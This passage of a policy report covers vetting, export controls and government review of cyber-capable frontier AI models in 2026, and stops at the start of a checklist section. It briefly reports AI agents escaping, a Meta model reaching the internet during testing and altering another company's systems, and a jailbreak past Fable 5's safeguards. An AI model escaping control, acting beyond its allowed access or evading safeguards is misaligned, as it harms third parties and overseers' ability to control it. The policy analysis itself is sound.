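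**Published criteria** could help attackers by showing them what to fake. The danger is small if the criteria are hard to fake, such as a year-old registration or a listing in an official register. Developers can keep the signals they use to detect false applications secret, as banks do with their fraud checks. Anthropic's detailed guide shows that a developer can publish a good deal. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer and include an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". RUSI suggests that companies agree on minimum disclosure now and leave formal standards for later.

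**Non-discrimination** would let a company refuse an applicant for being risky but not for being a competitor. Enforcing this should not require letting in criminals. An outside auditor could, for example, compare similar applications that had different results. Nationality is the difficult case, because a foreign hospital may be harmless while its government has the power to take over its account. Anthropic or an approved firm could scan the hospital's software and send back only the patches, which would help the hospital without giving it or its government direct use of the model.

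Requiring a company to give notice before withdrawing access would be dangerous when it suspects misuse, because an attacker could use the notice period to attack. The company should be able to suspend the account immediately, then give its reasons and let someone who wasn't involved review the decision quickly. The reasons might have to leave out how the company detected the activity. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind, and such a body could hear appeals.

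Other changes rarely justify a sudden cut-off, since it is practical to give notice when nobody suspects the user. For example, OpenAI has told users that it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and Anthropic gave Defense Access users until 15 December to adopt stricter logins.

**Continuity** of access matters most during an attack, when losing access because of a minor rule can do a lot of damage. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 Red Team users loses access for all of them until it is back within the limit. An administrator who adds a 76th person during an emergency would shut out the other 75. An OpenAI user who has lost every sign-in method has to wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key. OpenAI should keep this wait, which is meant to stop thieves, but it could let a second approved person at the same organisation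 take over.

When a company isn't sure whether to trust a user, it could move the account to a lower access tier instead of closing it. An attacker would then have fewer capabilities to misuse, and a legitimate defender could still analyse malware. No developer can promise continued access if a government orders it cut off, as ENISA discovered, so hospitals would still need a backup model.

**Help with costs** conflicts least with keeping attackers out, because a company can vet a subsidised applicant as strictly as a paying one. Prices have already fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, 68% below the April prices for Mythos Preview. A hypothetical scan in which the model reads 200 million tokens and writes 10 million would have cost $6,250 at the April prices and would cost $2,000 now.

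The first subsidies did not go mainly to the organisations that needed them most. If Anthropic had divided its $100 million in credits evenly among 200 organisations, each would have received $500,000, enough for 80 such scans at April prices. Apple and JPMorganChase could have paid for their own scans, though Anthropic had good reason to want their software checked quickly. Now that Anthropic sells access routinely, credits would help small utilities, clinics and volunteer projects more.

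A rural water utility with one IT employee may struggle to meet the security requirements for a restricted model, understand its results or install the repairs. For many such organizations, these are bigger problems than the price of tokens. Anthropic's rules allow a managed service, in which an approved firm's staff run the model and the customer receives only the finished work. One firm could do this for dozens of utilities, leaving far fewer logins for an attacker to steal. Someone would still have to pay for the service and the repairs the firm recommends.

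## Using export controls to restrict a model

A developer can lose the right to serve users even if it has vetted them carefully. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone that evening. The department acted under export law, which Congress designed mainly for goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so it was unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting.

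### Exports, licences and published information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian items that also have military uses. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export is usually what it sounds like, such as shipping a chip abroad or emailing a design to a customer in another country. A deemed export takes place inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows a controlled design to a Russian colleague at the next desk, the law treats her as having sent it to Russia. (A colleague with permanent US residence doesn't count as foreign.)

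A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS normally sets these requirements in published rules, but it can also notify a single company that a product now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one in 2025 about sales to China, according to Mondaq (2026).

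The rules don't cover published information. If anyone can get a technical document without restriction, its author needs no licence to send it abroad, however useful it might be to a foreign army. BIS has narrowed this exclusion before. Since 2020, files that a machine can use to make a gun have stayed controlled even after someone posts them online.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. It created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries. But as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, the rule excluded models whose weights were public. A developer would therefore have needed permission to sell a copy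 of its weights to a bank in India, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

The exclusion had a practical basis, since publication cannot be undone, but it also let developers avoid the licence requirement by publishing.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in a new rule on chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). So in June 2026 the government had a rule on weights that it wasn't enforcing and no published rule on access to a hosted model.

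### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for approved users. In April it had held back a different model, Mythos Preview, as Neowin's *Anthropic pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US export control order* reports. Some accounts confuse the models, such as Mondaq's, which dates Mythos 5 to April. The difference matters because Anthropic did not suspend Mythos Preview in June.

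Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its main requirement, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, was that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models, including any deemed export, to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and even its foreign employees lost access.

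Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as the company put it in a quote published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not whether a user in Texas is American or Canadian. If Fable 5 had 100 million foreign users, even a passport check that caught 99.9% of them would miss 100,000, and each of those could put Anthropic in breach of the order. The only safe way to comply that evening was to turn both models off for everyone, including Americans.

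### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what had made this more likely. Anthropic believed the real cause was the jailbreak. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it before release. Both accounts could be true, since officials learned of the jailbreak only after the release.

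In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nothing published so far shows that this dispute influenced the June order.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It also called the bypass narrow, meaning that it did not unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and said it relied on monitoring to catch attackers who got through. It argued that no frontier developer could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it.

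On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sent Lutnick an open letter asking him to lift the restrictions. The Atlantic Council counts more than 100 signatories and says they agreed with Anthropic that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

This argument about marginal risk is a good one if Anthropic described the bypass accurately. The signatories know the subject well, although many work for companies that use such models. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the same method might have unlocked something worse.

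The order is harder to defend as a remedy. A jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners, so a ban on foreigners would still have let American criminals use it. The ban would also have done little against a foreign intelligence service, which could open an account in an American's name. If the jailbreak was dangerous, the government should have asked Anthropic to take the model down for everyone until it had fixed the problem. The order did lead Anthropic to take the model down for everyone, but only because the company couldn't check users' nationality.

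### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. The letter giving this permission, which Reddie quotes, also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a national security review. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

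In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council. Only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5. None of these terms requires Anthropic to check the nationality of Fable 5's users, but during the shutdown the company changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect that information. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed nationality checks too.

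The Atlantic Council objects that the two sides negotiated this in private. BIS publishes its reasons for many restrictions in the Federal Register, but a developer preparing a release in July 2026 could not know what would trigger a similar order. Customers also had little protection. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian teams had lost access. Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, and since the controls are gone, a judge may never decide whether they were lawful.

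### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. Anthropic's servers receive her request and send back the summary, but the weights stay on the servers. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access.

BIS used to take a similar view of cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a company renting out computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The advice concerned computers, but its reasoning also fits models.

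The idea of a deemed export gives the government a stronger argument, but as Reddie explains, the government would have to treat access to a model's abilities like access to controlled technical knowledge. That comparison fits a foreign researcher at Anthropic who can open the weights, but it fits poorly for the lawyer in Toronto, who is outside the country and learns nothing about how the model is built. Sending an answer abroad might itself be an export if the answer contained controlled technology, such as the design of a missile part. That would justify blocking certain answers, but it wouldn't make a contract summary an export.

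The 2018 Act also lets the government restrict what Americans do to support foreign military intelligence services, even when no item crosses a border. That would be a sound basis for making Anthropic cut off a Chinese intelligence unit, but a poor one for cutting off hundreds of millions of people with no connection to such a unit. Lutnick also relied on a power to control emerging technologies, which an expert told Reuters the department had never used before. Officials are supposed to identify such technologies through a process that includes public comment, though the Act allows interim controls by letter.

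BIS went further in November 2026 with a new rule on remote access to chips. The rule has a firmer legal basis than the Fable 5 order because it covers American chips that a company has physically exported. BIS has long attached conditions to how people abroad use exported goods, but weights on a server in the United States involve no comparable physical export. BIS had also asked Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that it doubted its existing powers even over chips.

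BIS now also claims that its 2023 rules already banned renting Chinese companies advanced chips located in third countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many companies had understood those rules differently. So a developer can't rely on the old advice about cloud services, even though it has the better legal argument about ordinary customers.

### Free speech and the encryption cases

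The government has tried before to restrict the spread of software through licensing. In the 1990s, it regulated strong encryption much like a weapon, and two academics sued over the restrictions.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it, but officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that lets the government block speech before anyone hears it. They objected especially to the lack of firm deadlines and court review. The full court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The panel's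 opinion is still influential, but it is not binding because it was withdrawn.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials had told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but would need a licence for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may still regulate what code does if the restriction serves an important interest and is no broader than necessary.

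Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because people learn little from reading them, whereas a programmer can learn a method from reading an encryption program. Researchers do publish weights so that others can test their findings, and a court might protect publication as scientific exchange. It would probably follow *Junger* and consider what the model can do. A licence rule that covered only models with a proven ability to break into hardened networks would have a much better chance of being upheld than one covering every large model.

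A customer who sends requests to a hosted model publishes no weights, so neither case applies directly. But users exchange text with the model, and Americans could argue that the order cut off their access to information. The procedural objection in *Bernstein* is more useful to them. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". The 2018 Act exempts such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, although people can still bring constitutional claims.

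### Why published weights escape

Under these rules, the government's control is weakest over the form of distribution that a developer can monitor least.

| What the developer does | Is it an export under the ordinary rules? | Can the developer monitor use? |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a customer abroad use a hosted model | Doubtful, though the June order treated it as one | Yes |
| Lets a foreign employee in the US open the weights | Probably, as a deemed export | Yes |
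| Sends the weights privately to a company abroad | Yes | Only as far as a contract allows |
| Publishes the weights | No | No |

A jailbreak might work on two equally capable American models, one hosted and one with published weights. The hosted model's provider can search its records for attackers who used the jailbreak (Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days), and the government can order that model offline within hours. The government has no comparable power over the model with published weights.

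The June order gave foreign customers another reason to prefer models they can download. Legion's Canadian teams could have kept working if they had been running an open-weight model on their own machines. American developers are less likely to respond by publishing their best models, because they earn money from hosting them.

Extending export controls to published weights would remove the inconsistency but create other problems. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check who was downloading a model, which would end open access, and that controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and rely more on the companies that provide access to models, which are often better placed to act. That is sensible for hosted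 models, including open-weight ones that customers rent from a cloud company, but it doesn't help with an attacker who runs the weights on his own server.

### Chokepoints

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Joe Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where a few companies handle something that everyone needs. Whether he is right depends on how many chokepoints remain and what a government could achieve at each.

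Computing power is the most promising target for export controls, because few companies make advanced chips and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. According to the National Law Review, the November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending covered chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit also applies to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, rates about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

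The largest Chinese models have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Training a model of that size on 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about two years. The rule could slow down the next Chinese frontier model, at least for developers that rely on rented American chips. It would do almost nothing about models that are already public. GLM-5.3 can run on about 16 H100s, so a Chinese company could run more than 40 copies without reaching the limit, and the limit doesn't apply to a criminal gang based in Europe.

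BIS could also require a licence before anyone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, much as it kept control of gun files after people posted them. A government can prevent the weights from spreading only before they are published. But a US licence would apply mainly to American developers, while many of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies that already had the weights in China. The requirement would also face the free-speech objections raised in the encryption cases.

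The US government can put pressure on the Chinese companies that develop the models. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some of them on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to deal with. A listing could cut off a developer's access to American chips and software, but anyone could still download the models it had already published.

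Cloud companies and download sites are the last point where a model can be restricted before it reaches the user. Z.ai sells its models through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, which can check their customers and close accounts. These measures would stop some attackers and inconvenience others, but they do not require export controls, and a well-funded group can avoid them by buying its own machines.

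Export controls are therefore better at delaying the training of a future open-weight model than at limiting the use of one that already exists. Even that delay has limited value to the United States if Chinese developers keep improving. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead.

### China's draft rules

China has proposed to control the weights directly. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI items.

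According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), one ban covers AI that writes malicious code and automatically changes it to avoid detection, if the technology meets stated thresholds and can attack critical information infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find vulnerabilities would need only a licence, because defenders use it too. This distinction is hard to apply to a general model that can do both with the same weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think a system's category may depend partly on whether a company designed it mainly for a sensitive use. If so, a general-purpose model that is good at hacking might avoid the ban.

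The draft's controls on leading models are broader. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- **Training:** at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in the withdrawn US rule. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October.
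- **Size:** at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk found four Chinese models that qualified, including Kimi K3.
- **World-leading ability:** a place in the global top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, number of requests, safety, training efficiency or other measures.

A model's size does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. In the British and American assessment, Kimi K3, which is over the size limit, did poorly at exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 is less than half the limit but nearly matched Mythos in Anthropic's tests. The draft would cover GLM-5.3 only if it ranked in the top ten on one of five measures. That criterion is loose enough to cover dozens of models, since even with one ranking per measure, up to 50 could qualify, and evaluators often disagree about the order.

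The draft treats hosted access almost the opposite way from Lutnick's order. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company that owned the servers could get an automatic licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal report that the ministry also plans to exclude model services. The lawyer in Toronto could then probably use a model hosted in China, while a Canadian cloud company would need a licence before it received the weights. This approach fits the risk of losing control of the weights better than a ban based on the user's nationality.

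China has not solved the problem of published weights, however. A ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Companies doing open-source development would get automatic licences, which let them export as soon as they register the export. The government might therefore learn of a release in advance, which the US rules do not provide for, but it would not necessarily stop the release.

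The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not adopted the draft as of 20 November, when Akin still described the 40 additions as proposals. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights. The proposed ban may have encouraged Chinese developers to weaken their models' offensive abilities, but ChinaTalk points out that the draft also gives them a reason to publish their largest models quickly, because the final rule would not cover weights made public before it takes effect.

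## Setting up a standing government review

When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, nobody outside the government knew what standard the model had failed. Ten days earlier, President Trump had told other agencies to design a more regular procedure for examining the most capable models before release. Under a standing review of this kind, developers could know in advance which models are covered, how long the review takes and what happens to a model that does badly. Developers did not have this information in the first months of the American review because the White House kept the rules secret.

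### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It creates a category called the "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides whether a model has passed, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but can't hack would probably not be covered.

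The order asks the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework, with advice from the White House and NIST. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure

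The order rules out treating any of this as authority for a mandatory licence, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a licence by order anyway, without an existing statute to rely on. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't use it to sue if the government holds its model for 60 days.

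An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and later signed a narrower version.

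The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, checks them and helps distribute patches. It directs CISA to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Slow patching can waste most of a head start, so these measures may protect more people than the review does, if the agencies carry them out well.

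### What is known about the framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The White House then previewed the framework to selected technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest developers. Companies that have read the rules can plan their testing and release dates around them, which start-ups without access cannot do.

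The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AISI, which tests American models. OpenAI seems to have kept sharing its models, since AISI published its Astra results on 1 December.

The government has meanwhile started other projects. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, first met on 15 October. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a study of AI risks and plans a system for developers to report breaches and jailbreaks, but did not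 discuss new laws or rules. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes these practices.

On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These audits could reveal careless practices inside a company, but none of the announced milestones involves deciding whether a model is safe to release.

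### The exemption for open-weight models

The order makes no exception for models whose weights anyone may download, but the framework apparently does. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reads the exemption as covering both American and Chinese models. He attributes it partly to a campaign by the Little Tech Association and Nvidia, which sells chips used to run such models. They wanted to prevent export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and MacCarthy thinks the exemption gave them more than they needed.

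Supporters of open models say the models help small companies compete, and that reviewing their safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. A ban on a model that failed its review would also be hard to enforce. Tony Peng, a journalist who covers Chinese AI, expects a ban would stop legitimate American companies from using the model while criminals abroad still downloaded it.

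MacCarthy replies that open models can cause the same harm as closed ones. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in dropping the review for that reason. He also thinks a ban would work better than its critics expect, because most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large American clouds, which US law can reach.

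A ban would deter ordinary users more than a capable gang. The ease of removing safeguards is a reason to test the model without them before publication, not a good argument against review. Review would not delay most open-weight models, since they trail the frontier by several months and many would fall below the cyber threshold.

The better argument for the exemption is that a review might delay only American publishers, because a Chinese developer has no duty to show Washington a model before publishing it. A 30-day delay is a small burden when publication is permanent, but an American company could lose customers if a Chinese rival released a similar model in the same month. MacCarthy would make review a condition of access to the American market for every developer. That would give Chinese companies with American customers a reason to take part, although it wouldn't stop anyone from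 downloading models those companies published in China.

### Whether the review is already a licence

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The government shut down Fable 5 less than two weeks after promising not to require licences. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to give everyone access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

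Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme an involuntary licensing regime and said even the administration didn't seem to know what a developer had to do to pass. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the Fable 5 shutdown the worst version of licensing because it came after release and followed no agreed test.

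The events of June and July fit this description well. A company that has watched a rival lose its main product overnight has good reason to accept a "request". The evidence for later months is thinner. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so the government was not holding everything back. But outsiders can't tell whether the government reviewed those models quickly, reviewed them privately long before their release, or never asked to see them.

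A regulator with a licensing statute has to work within it, and a company can usually challenge a refusal in court. A company that accepts an informal request has no refusal to challenge. Conner worries that a president could use this informal discretion to favour a political ally or a company in which his family has invested. He cites no case of this with a model release, but the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use gives the concern some basis.

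The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, fears the same abuse but reaches the opposite conclusion. It says any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool, and prefers that developers voluntarily give the Commerce Department's testing centre a few weeks with each new model. That arrangement found problems with little effort while everyone cooperated. But when a company refuses, the government has to improvise, which is roughly what officials say happened with Fable 5.

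### What 30 days cost defenders

Government review delays a model's defensive uses as well as its dangerous ones. Under the order, the government's 30 days come before the release to other trusted partners, so a bank or hospital supplier may have to wait too. If rivals will publish a comparable model in four months anyway, the 30 days take up about a quarter of the defenders' head start.

The loss is smaller if the delay also slows the rivals down, for example because they have to wait to copy the new model's outputs. Let L be the head start without a review, d the delay before outside defenders get the model, and s the share of that delay that also holds back rivals. The remaining head start is

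L − (1 − s) × d

If L is four months and d is 30 days, defenders lose 25% of their head start when s is zero and 12% when s is one half. The table assumes the worse case, where s is zero and rivals aren't delayed. It also assumes that defenders fix half of the remaining known flaws every three months once they have the model.

| Delay for outside defenders | Part of a 4-month head start lost | Flaws fixed before attackers catch up | Part of a 7-month head start lost | Flaws fixed before attackers catch up |
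|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 0% | 80% |
| 14 days | 11% | 56% | 7% | 78% |
| 30 days | 25% | 50% | 14% | 75% |
| 90 days | 74% | 21% | 42% | 61% |

The 90 days in the May draft would have used up most of a short head start. The 30 days in the signed order use up much less, and the government can reduce the delay further by reviewing a finished model during the weeks its developer already spends testing it before release. If a developer tests for three weeks and gives the government access on the first day, a 30-day review adds only nine days.

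The government could also share the software flaws it finds during its 30 days. The clearinghouse is a natural route, but the order does not require the NSA to share what it learns from a covered model. The NSA has a reason to keep some flaws secret because it uses them to spy on foreign networks.

The simplest remedy is to give a few vetted defenders access to the model when the government starts its review. Something like this happened with GPT-5.6, which partners could use during the 12 days between its preview and its reported approval. General users and any defenders who weren't partners had to wait.

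### Why companies' own limits may not hold

A government review matters more because developers can rewrite their own capability thresholds instead of keeping to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

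Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a developer that pauses alone bears the whole burden, and the public gains little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next month. Each company may therefore prefer that everyone pause, yet carry on because it expects the others to. Anthropic still delayed its next model in November after giving up the pledge, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

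OpenAI describes the same difficulty in *People must remain in control of the future*. It says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Companies could privately agree on the shared thresholds it proposes, but any of them could leave the agreement. A law would hold all developers in its jurisdiction to the same rule.

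After AI agents escaped over the summer, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting with a power to investigate. A review before release needs this kind of follow-up because people keep finding new jailbreaks after a model is out.

Amodei's proposal of 30 November also calls for a law, but it addresses a different risk. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic already waits 14 days. The rule would restrict research inside the company, so defenders could use the model throughout the wait. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, objected that the plan does nothing to keep regulators in check, and that rules for companies with large legal teams let those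 companies shut others out. His objection applies to any review and is a good reason to limit the reviewers' powers.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act is public and binding, but it doesn't make developers wait for approval. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious, large-scale harm. The European Commission can add other models using criteria in the Act, such as their abilities and number of users. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

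A developer of such a model must assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by attacking its safeguards. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act's preamble mentions both theft and accidental leaks and suggests securing the weights. American federal law has no comparable duty for frontier developers in general.

The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models that do pose systemic risk therefore have the same duties to test them and reduce their risks, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. The largest Chinese models are above the EU's training compute threshold but below the 10^26 operations used in some American proposals.

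Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work better on a hosted model than on published weights.

The threshold is also a rough guide to danger. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls training compute a useful first screen because a developer knows the number before training starts. But post-training can greatly change what a model can do while using little compute, as it did with GLM-5.3. The American benchmark is better in this respect because it measures the ability itself.

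### Bills in Congress

The broadest bill De Mooy discusses is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to set rules for restricting a model.

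The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported a bill, they would need four more senators to get past a filibuster, or 11 more senators and about 40 more representatives to override a veto. Trump opposes binding AI rules, so a strong standalone bill would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

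Narrower measures have a better chance of passing. Wiblin thinks both parties would support requiring companies to secure their weights before they train more powerful models, and perhaps requiring them to report incidents to Congress. Members could attach a measure to a spending bill that the President can't easily veto. A weight-security law would close one of the largest gaps between American and European rules, but it would not govern release.

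A more ambitious proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as bank examiners do in banks. They would see problems earlier than a reviewer who receives a finished model, but examiners who spend years inside one company can become too sympathetic to it.

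### Six tests for a fair review

The main critics of the American framework accept that governments may need to review or restrict dangerous models, but they object to how the administration has done it. Their proposals overlap enough to make a checklist.

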